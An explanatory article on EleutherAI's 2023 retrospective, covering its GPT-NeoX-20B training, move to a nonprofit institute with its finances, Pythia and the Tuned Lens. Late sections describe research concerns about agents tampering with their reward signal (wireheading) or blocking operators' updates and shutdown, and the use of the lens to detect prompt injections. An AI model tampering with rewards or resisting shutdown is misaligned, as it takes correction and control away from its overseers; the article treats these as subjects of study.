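# EleutherAI's Second Retrospective, "The View from 30,000 Feet" (March 2023)

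## What does the post say, and what came before it?

"The View from 30,000 Feet: Preface to the Second EleutherAI Retrospective" is a blog post published on 2 March 2023 by EleutherAI, a research collective that works from a public server on the chat platform Discord. In the post, EleutherAI looks back on about eighteen months of work, says goodbye to two of its founders and announces that it is becoming a nonprofit institute. The post was a stopgap until EleutherAI published the full retrospective, a longer account of the same period.

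EleutherAI became known for building large language models and giving them away. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download, run, inspect and modify it. An open-source model also comes with the training data and code that other people need to reproduce or study it.

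### The first year

EleutherAI began as an attempt to replicate GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020 without releasing the weights. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the Discord server that July for people who wanted to do this work in public, according to EleutherAI's own short history. The founders first called the server LibreAI and soon renamed it after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), a workshop paper in which members describe how the collective works.

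The first retrospective, a post full of jokes and chat logs that EleutherAI published for the server's first birthday in July 2021, covers the rest of that year. Leahy still had access to plenty of TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, from an earlier project with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Nobody expected to get very far with them. The group also needed training text, since OpenAI had not released its own. Members found raw web crawls so poor that they built their own dataset, the Pile. It contained 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, program code and film subtitles.

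The paper on the Pile went online on New Year's Day 2021. A day later EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would supply enough GPUs (the chips used for most AI training) to train a model the size of GPT-3. The deal involved no money. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI would thank the company publicly, make a smaller version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the weights.

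Meanwhile, members had used the TPUs to train two smaller models, called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They considered these practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The interest surprised them. In June they released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that did about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. By the anniversary, the collective had code that it expected to work at 175 billion parameters and beyond, but it had no hardware to run it on.

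The first retrospective also has a statement of purpose that the preface would later lean on. People knew EleutherAI as the group building an open GPT-3, the members wrote, but "this was never our final ambition". They wanted outsiders to be able to study such models, above all for alignment, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. (Its usual counterpart is capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful.)

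### The preface and the full retrospective

The preface has three parts. The first lists research. The second covers new organizations that grew out of the server or alongside it, and the departure of Leahy and Black for Conjecture, their alignment company. The third announces the EleutherAI Institute and a turn towards alignment, interpretability (research into what a neural network computes internally and how) and the study of how models learn. EleutherAI posted a nearly identical version on 7 March on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk.

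For the research, EleutherAI gives totals: 28 papers, dozens of trained models and 10 codebases in 18 months. The wording matters here, because these are papers that "EleutherAI members have authored", and members also worked on other people's projects. The five highlights are a mixture of that kind:

- *GPT-NeoX-20B* describes the collective's largest language model. EleutherAI led it.
- *VQGAN-CLIP* describes a method for making and editing images from a written description. It too was EleutherAI's own, though the method dates from the spring of 2021 and only the write-up belongs to the period.
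- *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* introduced T0, a model that learned from many tasks phrased as ordinary written instructions and could then handle tasks it had not seen. BigScience, a separate and much larger research collaboration, led the work, as the preface acknowledges.
- The workshop paper on how the collective works gave a name to its habit of doing the research itself in public, and not just releasing the results: science in the open.
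- *OpenFold* retrained AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. EleutherAI describes its own role as minor, mostly help with interpretability, computing power and the running of large machines.

Three of the five were EleutherAI's own, including one paper about EleutherAI. The preface acknowledges that the other two, T0 and OpenFold, were not. It gives no such breakdown for the total of 28, which is better read as the work of a network of people than of one laboratory.

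The full retrospective strongly supports that reading. Under the heading "identity crisis", EleutherAI describes a long lull after February 2022 in which members sometimes wondered whether the collective was over. From April to July of that year, it led very little research as an organization, mainly just finally writing up VQGAN-CLIP. The preface leaves this out and makes the eighteen months look like steady success that ran into one practical obstacle, the difficulty of doing research on top of a full-time job.

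The full retrospective is also between three and four times as long as the preface, and it covers the period in order, including chat logs, failed plans and mistakes. It appears above the preface in EleutherAI's list of posts, which puts the newest first, so it was published second. It mentions a paper on Pythia, a later family of models, as still under review, which points to the spring of 2023. It is still an organization's account of itself, but readers can check the preface's main highlight against a firmer source, because the people who trained the model also published a technical paper.

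### GPT-NeoX-20B

By the summer of 2021, a worldwide GPU shortage had stopped work on EleutherAI's next model, which the group later described as "a pipe dream" at that point. CoreWeave then finished its cluster. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, or 96 in all. The network linking the servers was of a type new to EleutherAI's members, who spent two weeks on trial and error before they were happy with it.

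After starting the training run, EleutherAI's members realized they had forgotten about storage. Unlike most developers, they wanted to keep every checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters saved during training) so that researchers could later study how the model had changed as it learned, but the disk was too small to hold them all. They judged it safest to leave the run alone and periodically move old checkpoints to other storage by hand. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

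(The training logs were public throughout. Members had left them up unannounced to see who was watching, and the first person to notice, as far as they could tell, was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone ignored.)

EleutherAI planned to release the model at the end of 2021, a year after the Pile. But when the run reached the end of the Pile, at about 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error was still falling, so members started a second pass through the same text. Developers at the time usually stopped after one. Several groups had also reported gains from removing duplicates from their data, whereas the Pile deliberately repeats some of its better sources. Black and colleagues saw no sign of harm on text they had held back from training, but so many researchers had found the opposite that it was hard to rule out some harm.

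### How many tokens?

EleutherAI writes in the full retrospective that it stopped training in late January 2022, during that second pass and after 400 billion tokens, and that this happened to produce the first "chinchilla-optimal" language model.

The term comes from a paper that DeepMind published in March 2022. Its authors asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They found that the two should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and trained a model named Chinchilla to demonstrate it. For a model of 20 billion parameters the sum is short:

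20 tokens per parameter × 20 billion parameters = 400 billion tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter. By this rule, it was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on, and GPT-NeoX-20B was about the right size.

The trouble is that the 400 billion does not match the model's own paper. Black and colleagues report that each training step used 1,538 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and that training took 150,000 steps:

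1,538 × 2,048 × 150,000 ≈ 472 billion tokens

The draft that Black and colleagues released with the weights and EleutherAI's page for the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, both give the same batch size and number of steps. The settings in the paper's appendix nearly agree. Each copy of the model occupied eight GPUs, so the cluster held twelve copies. Each copy processed 32 batches of 4 sequences before each update, which makes 1,536 sequences per step, not 1,538, and again about 472 billion tokens in total.

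The full retrospective's figure of 400 billion tokens is more likely imprecise than a sign that the members stopped early. It corresponds to about 127,000 steps, but the paper gives the length of the run as 150,000 steps and describes a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that shrinks on a schedule ending at exactly that point.

The remark is still roughly right after the correction. The model has 20.55 billion parameters, so 472 billion tokens comes to 23 per parameter. That is some 15% over the target, which is close enough for a rule of thumb. A bigger reservation is that DeepMind's researchers worked out their rule for training without repeated text. If the Pile holds about 300 billion tokens, more than a third of the tokens used to train GPT-NeoX-20B were repeats.

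EleutherAI also calls the falling error a first hint of DeepMind's result, but that seems too generous. The falling error showed that this model could still learn from more text. To show that 20 billion parameters was the right size for the computing power used, EleutherAI would have had to train larger and smaller models with the same computing power and compare them, as DeepMind did.

### The release and the merging bug

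EleutherAI (2022) announced the model on its blog, and CoreWeave (2022) issued a press release on 2 February. For the first week, people could use the model only through an online service that CoreWeave ran with a partner. EleutherAI delayed the download to thank the donors of its computing power, and its members spent the week hurriedly testing and writing. On 9 February, EleutherAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use, along with a draft of the paper.

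The members also offered the partly trained checkpoints, which had kept crashing the run, to anyone who asked. A year later, they had received no serious requests.

In the preface, EleutherAI calls GPT-NeoX-20B the largest and "most performant" open-source autoregressive language model at the time of its release (autoregressive models produce text one token after another). The size claim is easy to confirm, because the next-largest models that anyone could download had 13 billion parameters. FairSeq 13B, an English-language model, was one of them. The performance claim is harder to confirm, partly because of EleutherAI's own actions.

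The announcement originally reported that the new model did worse than FairSeq 13B on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, two common tests that involve completing a passage of text. According to the full retrospective, this was false. The model's weights were split into pieces, or shards, on different GPUs during training, and a bug in the code that merged them damaged the result. The paper's figures all come from the unmerged model, which did better. EleutherAI complains that people kept asking about the model's disappointing scores long afterwards.

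The complaint is fair for LAMBADA, where the paper reports 72.0% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 70.9% for FairSeq. It is wrong for HellaSwag, where the unmerged model still scored 53.5% against FairSeq's 55.4%. Black and colleagues call HellaSwag by far their weakest result and find it "largely inexplicable". The bug made the model look worse than it was, but it did not cause the HellaSwag gap, so the full retrospective is wrong to group the two tests together.

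Scores of this kind can also change a lot with small differences in how a test is scored. EleutherAI gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Testers usually measure the probability a model assigns to the letter of the right answer, such as "C". When members measured the probability of the answer's text instead, accuracy rose about as much as it would from replacing a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 175-billion-parameter one.

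GPT-NeoX-20B beat FairSeq 13B on 22 of the paper's 32 evaluations, lost on 4 and came within the margin of error on 6. These results support the preface's claim well if the comparison is limited to models that people could download. The largest GPT-3, which the founders had set out to replicate, was almost nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B and was still ahead on most of the language tests.

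## Why did a volunteer collective become a nonprofit institute?

In the preface, EleutherAI says it decided to incorporate because most of its contributors had jobs and could not keep up cutting-edge AI research on top of a forty-hour week. An institute could pay them to do the research instead.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because members also had jobs in 2020 and 2021, when they built the Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The pandemic accounts for part of the difference. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who joined as a volunteer in 2020, recalls in *Transcript of Currents 087*, a spring 2023 podcast interview on The Jim Rutt Show, that everyone was stuck at home then with a lot of free time. The bigger change, according to the full retrospective, was that by 2022 members could get paid to do much the same work elsewhere.

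### The lull of 2022

EleutherAI blames its "identity crisis" on a vicious cycle. Several leaders left for new employers, and the active members who stayed spent most of their effort on other groups' projects, such as BigScience. That left less research going on in the server. People wanted to be where the activity was, so more of them went to work elsewhere, which reduced activity in the server further.

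According to *EleutherAI*, a workshop paper from October 2022, the collective had no formal membership, and a project started when someone got interested in a question and persuaded other volunteers to help. The paper also acknowledges that people who were keen at first often drifted away, or delivered their work late or not at all. Members wrote this five months before the preface, so they did not invent the complaint about unpaid work for the announcement.

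The preface and the full retrospective together name these departures:

| Who left | Where they went | What they work on there |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | Conjecture, a company in London | Alignment |
| Louis Castricato | CarperAI, a lab he started | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers |
| Tanishq Abraham | MedARC, a group he started | Medical uses of AI |
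| Leo Gao and Ben Wang | OpenAI | Alignment (Gao) and language models (Wang) |
| Most members with experience of text-to-image models | Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion | Image generation |

Gao was the third founder, and Wang had co-written GPT-J, but EleutherAI does not mention either move in the preface. In fact all three founders had left for other organizations, one of them for the maker of GPT-3. (Gao still joined in alignment discussions on the server.)

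Some of the preface's news was also old. Conjecture launched in March 2022 and announced itself on 8 April, so Leahy had been running another organization for about a year when he wrote that he was "officially stepping down". CarperAI's separation is harder to date. Castricato set out to build it in the spring of 2022, but the workshop paper, which he co-authored, still calls it a research lab within EleutherAI. By March 2023, EleutherAI counted it among three groups that had left. Perhaps it separated over the winter, or perhaps nobody had needed to decide which groups belonged to EleutherAI, since anyone who took part could call themselves a member.

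Some of the work EleutherAI's members did elsewhere eventually helped EleutherAI. At BigScience, they met Hailey Schoelkopf, who later joined the Institute's staff, and Colin Raffel, who joined its board.

### Biderman's plan

Leahy had concluded that volunteers will not do boring work without pay, which was one of his reasons for founding Conjecture. Stella Biderman, another leading EleutherAI researcher, came to a similar view. She thought the collective was too chaotic, and that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She had offers from companies that build language models, but she wanted to keep working on open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 quietly planning how to reorganize EleutherAI as a nonprofit research institute.

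Biderman wanted to reverse the cycle, starting by bringing serious work back to the server. People, including many who never joined a project, had come there because they could watch and talk to researchers doing such work. She opened a public channel for her own project, Pythia, and persuaded two established members, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to organize projects on the server as well. She also helped current and former contributors find funding so that they could treat EleutherAI as a part-time job.

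EleutherAI says the plan gradually worked over the second half of 2022, with support from Stability AI that it calls critical. EleutherAI did not incorporate as an institute until early 2023, so it is hard to credit the new legal form with the recovery. A few organizers, some part-time pay and a generous donor seem to have been enough to restart the research.

Biderman told the news site TechCrunch that a formal organization could hire full-time staff and take on longer projects than volunteers could manage. Her comments appear in *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), LBCI's reprint of TechCrunch's story on the Institute's launch.

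### Why not a company?

A group that needs to pay people can become a nonprofit or a for-profit company. Conjecture's founders had faced the same need and chose a for-profit company. Conjecture (2022) announced that a company with products on the market was the best way to reach its goals, partly because it could raise investment quickly.

Biderman called nonprofit status "a no-brainer" for a group focused on research and open source. Purohit told The NonProfit Times, a trade publication, that it was more "on brand" and allowed EleutherAI to accept funding from Hugging Face and Stability AI. These reasons are fairly weak, since companies also do research and release open-source software, and they can raise far more money.

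Biderman gave a better argument two years later, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). She said that the world needs experts in developing AI who have no financial stake in its commercial success. According to the Chronicle, she had turned down a prominent venture capitalist's offer in order to stay in that position. He had promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than thirty times its annual budget, if it gave up its status as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities.

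Foundations were still wary of her and kept asking how they could know she would not "pull an OpenAI". OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 so it could take investors' money.

### Who were the twenty researchers?

The preface names three people to run the Institute. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment, and Purohit head of engineering. EleutherAI also promised a board of directors that would include Leahy and Raffel, then at the University of North Carolina.

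EleutherAI writes that "over twenty of our regular contributors are now working full-time doing research" in the same sentence that announces it is forming an institute. That number may not be the size of the institute's staff, because EleutherAI does not say who was paying these people, and at least some of its regular contributors had other employers. The NonProfit Times nevertheless linked the number to the new institute, writing that it "will allow" more than 20 contributors to work full time.

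Two of the three new leaders worked for companies. TechCrunch described Biderman as a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and Purohit was a full-time employee of Stability AI. Purohit told The Jim Rutt Show that some people who worked part-time at Stability would soon move to EleutherAI, now that it was a nonprofit.

The Institute's accounts also make twenty full-time employees look unlikely, at least in the first year. The Institute spent $1,177,645 on pay and benefits in 2023, according to figures from its 2024 tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US nonprofits. That is less than $59,000 each for twenty people. In 2024, the Institute's six highest-paid people all earned more than $100,000.

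The average is a rough guide, because the Institute was probably still hiring during 2023. For 2024 it reported 15 employees and seven workers in Europe and Asia, who may or may not be among the 15. If they are not, the Institute had over twenty workers by then, though not necessarily full-time. The preface most likely means that more than twenty people in EleutherAI's circle had full-time research jobs, several of them at other organizations.

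### Was it independent of its donors?

TechCrunch listed the Institute's backers as Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design-software company Canva, the cloud computing company Lambda Labs, and Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub. The Decoder also listed CoreWeave. Most of these backers had supported EleutherAI before, since the workshop paper thanks CoreWeave, Stability, Lambda and Friedman for their support. Friedman had also invested in Conjecture.

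TechCrunch doubted that EleutherAI could stay independent of companies like Stability and Hugging Face, which had raised large amounts of venture capital. It cited as evidence a study that found a correlation between donations and nonprofits' willingness to comment on proposed government rules. The study is suggestive at most, because commenting on rules is quite different from choosing what to research.

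Biderman replied that EleutherAI did not develop models "at the behest of commercial entities", and that its variety of sponsors made it more independent. She said that depending on a single technology company would be a much bigger problem.

That is a reasonable standard, but EleutherAI was close to failing it at the time. Stability paid Purohit's salary. In the podcast interview, recorded the same month, he called Stability the collective's biggest benefactor since 2022 and said that most of the previous year's research had run on Stability's computers. He also said the two organizations were building a new set of models together, with Stability supplying the computing power and some of the staff.

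Later donations came from a small group too. The 2024 return does not name the donors, but it does allow a rough count. To test how broad a charity's support is, US tax rules count each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total. The Institute's total for 2023 and 2024 was $4,768,709, of which $594,769 still counted after this limit:

2% × $4,768,709 ≈ $95,374 per donor

$594,769 ÷ $95,374 ≈ 6.2

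Each donor who went over the limit accounts for $95,374 of the amount that counted, so there were at most six of them. The money they gave beyond the limit makes up about 88% of the Institute's total support. Six large donors would still be better than one, but the return does not show whether one donor gave most of the money. It also would not show donated computing time, which charities leave out of their reported contributions.

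The mix of donors did become less commercial, and by 2025 it included two philanthropic funders, the Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire people to help her. Spread evenly, this is about $660,000 a year, or nearly a quarter of the Institute's 2024 revenue. Grants like this reduce EleutherAI's dependence on technology companies, but they are for specific work. Open Philanthropy chose to fund Belrose's programme because it fell within its own focus on the risks of advanced AI.

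The board gives more cause for concern than the venture capital did. At the end of 2024 it had three voting members: Biderman, Raffel and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, one of EleutherAI's main donors. Mostaque had already resigned as Stability's chief executive that March, as Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, but he still held one of the board's three votes. The return does not give the date he joined the board, so it is unclear whether he served on it while running Stability.

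There is no evidence that he steered the research. The Institute also has a conflict-of-interest policy that bars board members from voting on matters where they have a conflict. But it told the tax authorities that it does not make that policy, its governing documents or its financial statements public. This is legal, and anyone can read the tax return, but it is an awkward choice for an organization known for working in the open.

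Leahy is not on the list of board members for 2024. He may have left before then, or he may never have taken a seat. The NonProfit Times wrote in 2023 that he would join a "board of advisers", which would be a different role. His farewell message also suggests an advisory role, since he hands over "full control and responsibility" to his friends and offers to stay around for advice.

### The Institute since 2023

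The US tax authorities recognized the Institute as a charity in November 2023, according to Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile published by an accounting company. Its revenue rose from $1.96 million in 2023 to $2.81 million in 2024. Its spending nearly doubled, from $1.35 million to $2.57 million, and about three-quarters of the 2024 spending went on pay and benefits. So the Institute has used its money largely for the purpose stated in the preface, which was to let people do research as a job. It had no debts at the end of 2024, but its net assets of $845,000 would have covered only about four months of spending.

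The institute has stayed small. As of late 2026, EleutherAI reports having 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its *Staff* page lists 13 people, including only one of the three announced leaders, Biderman. Belrose is now head of interpretability, and nobody holds Huebner's or Purohit's old title.

EleutherAI does not seem to have announced when or why those two left. Neither was among the officers or best-paid employees on the 2024 return. Huebner wrote posts for EleutherAI's blog in May and July 2023, the second about Minetester, a tool for alignment experiments. His name is also on an October 2024 post, *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 2024), but it may have been left there by mistake from the Minetester post, because the blog's summary is copied from the summary of that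 post.

Paying people has not stopped them from leaving. Two of the six best-paid employees of 2024, Schoelkopf and the researcher Alex Mallen, are missing from the current staff page. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away some of her staff for three or four times their pay. Three of the six earned a salary of about $103,000 in 2024, so a competing offer for them would be about $300,000 to $400,000. Biderman, the Institute's highest-paid employee, earned $200,000.

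## Why did EleutherAI turn from building large models to studying them?

In the preface, EleutherAI also announces a shift from building large models to studying them. It says it began training them because researchers needed hands-on access to systems like GPT-3, which at the time meant building one and giving it away. Other groups were now releasing models too, so EleutherAI could do the research it had wanted the models for: interpretability, alignment and learning dynamics (how a model changes during training).

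The full retrospective supports this with a ranking of public language models, in which GPT-NeoX-20B fell from first place in February 2022 to a three-way tie for sixth by the end of that year. By then, the largest public model was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's leaders felt that "the torch had been passed".

### Had other groups taken over?

Other organizations were already releasing finished large models by the time of the retrospective, and they have released many more since. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the main models whose weights anyone can download. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024, which at 405 billion parameters is about twenty times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out in 2025, as did gpt-oss from OpenAI, which had not released GPT-3's weights. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed in the summer of 2026.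 Researchers who want a large model to experiment on don't have to wait for EleutherAI to train one.

To study learning dynamics, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training and a record of the text the model had been trained on by each one, because a finished model reveals little about how it developed. Few developers provide these. In Lambert's separate list of important research models released with weights, data and code, EleutherAI's own Pythia is the only entry between BLOOM, which BigScience released in July 2022, and OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2024. In September 2025, Naomi Saphra, who studies training and has written papers with Biderman, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that companies still rarely give researchers access to intermediate checkpoints.

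So the argument works for interpretability of finished models but fails for learning dynamics, one of the three subjects that EleutherAI said it was now free to study, because EleutherAI had to train another set of models first.

EleutherAI also gives itself generous credit in the preface when it writes that it gained this freedom "thanks to those efforts", meaning its own releases. Its members did help with BLOOM, but EleutherAI offers no evidence that its example persuaded the others. It had also once planned to train a model of GPT-3's size itself, and other groups did so first, which is less flattering than having handed the work over to them.

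### Pythia

Pythia is a family of 16 language models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes training each of eight sizes twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare small and large models without differences in training data confounding the comparison. They can also look up what text any checkpoint had been trained on.

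Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and there were 143,000 steps, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint before training began, then one every 1,000 steps. It also saved ten early ones, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, because models change fastest at the start:

1 + 143 + 10 = 154 checkpoints per model

Among the other model families that Biderman and colleagues surveyed, the most generous, GPT-Neo, offered 30. BLOOM offered 8 and Meta's OPT offered 2.

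The full retrospective gives Pythia's sizes as 19 million to 13 billion parameters, while the paper gives 70 million to 12 billion. These are the same models. On 20 January 2023, EleutherAI renamed them so that the sizes would include the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers at one end of the model and back into tokens at the other. The smallest model has 18.9 million parameters without them, and each of its two tables has about 50,000 rows of 512 numbers:

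18.9 million + 2 × 50,000 × 512 ≈ 70 million

This does not explain the name "13B", because the largest model has 11.3 billion parameters without the embedding tables and just under 12 billion with them. "13B" was probably the customary label for models of about that size. The full retrospective still used the old names months after EleutherAI had dropped them.

It also trained the whole family of models twice. After the first release, on 16 December 2022, members decided to fix some small inconsistencies in the training settings, and they replaced the models on 31 March 2023. The two rounds took 544,280 GPU-hours, or about 62 years on a single GPU.

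One of the paper's experiments asks whether models do better at arithmetic with numbers they have read more often. Biderman and colleagues asked several of the models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the first number had appeared in the text so far. They then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of these numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in percentage points was:

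| Training step | 160M model | 1B model | 2.8B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

A gap of 75.6 points means that the largest model, once fully trained, answered at least three-quarters of the questions correctly for common numbers and at most a quarter for rare ones. The gap stayed narrow in the small models, mainly because they rarely got anything right.

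Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when the larger models' accuracy starts to depend on how common a term is. The multiplication results look more gradual, since the accuracy gap between common and rare terms was already around 30 points at step 39,000. Frequency may not be the whole explanation, because the numbers people write most often, such as 2 and 10, are also easy to multiply by.

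Separating the two would mean changing the training text and training again. With Pythia this takes fairly little compute, because a researcher can start from a late checkpoint and repeat only the end of the run. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the run, for four of the models, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four then gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test that links pronouns to occupations. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the multiplication gap.

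The original family has only one run of each model on each dataset, so researchers cannot use it to tell how much of a result is due to chance. EleutherAI had estimated that 25 runs of each would cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which Biderman co-authored, addressed the question with a total of fifty training runs.

Researchers were still using Pythia in October 2026. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal states into words, uses Pythia as its main model and OLMo 2 as a cross-check. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Researchers can now get this kind of model, too, from groups other than EleutherAI, though they could not until 2024.

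### The Tuned Lens

Pythia lets researchers follow a model through its training. The Tuned Lens, another project that EleutherAI revived in 2022, lets them follow a single prediction through the model's layers. Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a blogger known as nostalgebraist developed it early that year, but it stalled until Nora Belrose took it over.

A language model of this type keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token it reads. Each layer adds an update to this list. After the last layer, the model rescales the numbers, a step known as LayerNorm, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get a score for every token that could come next. Nostalgebraist's earlier method, the logit lens, applies this final step to the hidden state h at an earlier layer:

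LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W

This effectively assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. In an example from GPT-Neo, the predictions make no sense before layer 21. In BLOOM, the top prediction at more than half the layers is often just the current input token.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give two reasons. The remaining updates do not average out to zero, and different layers can represent the same information differently. The Tuned Lens corrects for this with an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A and adds a list of numbers b. Each layer gets its own A and b:

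TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A × h + b)

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A and b, to bring the lens's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct next token, because otherwise it might learn things about language that the model had not.

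A close match could still mislead if the lens relied on parts of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the features that most affected the lens at layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They erased these one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. The features that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89 out of a possible 1.

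The lens was less useful for security. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model, and it was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method that uses only the middle layer did as well or better on eight of the nine.

Belrose's work grew into a group of projects on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. People will not always be able to check advanced models' answers, according to EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* page, so researchers would like to read a model's knowledge directly from its internal state. The Tuned Lens paper gives a small example of why this might work. When the prompt contained wrong worked examples, three models' predictions were most accurate at an early layer and had fallen to chance by the last one, so the models' internal states held better answers than their outputs. The hard part of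 ELK is working out which layer to believe, and the lens does not show this.

### Alignment-Minetest

EleutherAI's other alignment plan concerned agents, AI systems that act in an environment to earn a reward. The agent and whatever computes its reward are both part of that environment, though textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, the usual way to train agents, show the agent in a separate box. A capable enough agent might interfere with the reward signal instead of doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. It might also interfere with any mechanism that people install to correct it later.

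EleutherAI repeated this worry in a May 2023 statement on alignment, but acknowledged that it had not seen the problem in any deployed system. Alignment-Minetest was meant to let members study the problem by adapting Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, and looking for wireheading in agents that played in it. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* page lists a second aim, to study whether agents let their operators update them or shut them down.

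The May statement also sets out how EleutherAI would choose projects. It considered the field too young for a grand strategy, since researchers kept finding serious flaws in each new proposal, and so it adopted three tests:

- The volunteers and partners are enthusiastic about the project.
- EleutherAI believes that the project will not increase the overall risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. It would check this even for projects that looked like alignment research.
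- EleutherAI is better placed to do the project than anyone else, or the project is interesting or important and other researchers neglect it.

Only the second test would rule out much, and EleutherAI does not explain in the statement how it would apply that test. The first test describes how the collective had always worked, and almost any unusual idea that a member likes could pass the third.

Two months later, EleutherAI presented the project's result, Minetester, which lets an AI agent play the game and lets researchers program the rewards. As a demonstration, members trained a small network to chop wood. At first the standard method did not work at all, because an agent that acts at random almost never hits a tree. So they made the agent dig constantly, restricted its movements, and rewarded it for things like jumping and having a tree in view.

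They then tried to learn how the trained network found trees. When they mirrored a screenshot, the network turned the other way. It still worked at night, when trees were brighter than their surroundings, so it was not simply steering by light and dark. They found two neurons that seemed to detect trees, but they could not fully explain the network.

This is a tool and a partial piece of interpretability research, not a study of wireheading. The post describes no test in which the agent could tamper with its reward, and EleutherAI still called wireheading research its long-term goal. No such study seems to have followed. Another team later built its own training platform, *Craftium*, on the same engine (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), and the paper's table of eleven rival platforms does not include Minetester.

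### The programme in 2026

EleutherAI's late 2026 list of research themes includes neither Minetest nor wireheading. Besides privacy and security, its safety work now has two main parts. Behavioural safety is the study of when a model's answers reflect the model's knowledge rather than what training has rewarded it for saying, which is close to the old ELK question. Open-weight safety is the search for safeguards that still work when anyone can download and retrain the model, as in the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtering training data.

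The work on learning dynamics has continued most directly, under the name "interpretability over time". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task, through 300 billion tokens of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the whole field should work more like this. They complain that developers patch bad behaviour in finished models when they could ask why it developed. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties from its training, to step in when a run goes wrong, and eventually to design training that produces the properties they want. They acknowledge that this is a long way off, since developers can routinely predict a model's overall error before training it, but seldom its biases or safety.

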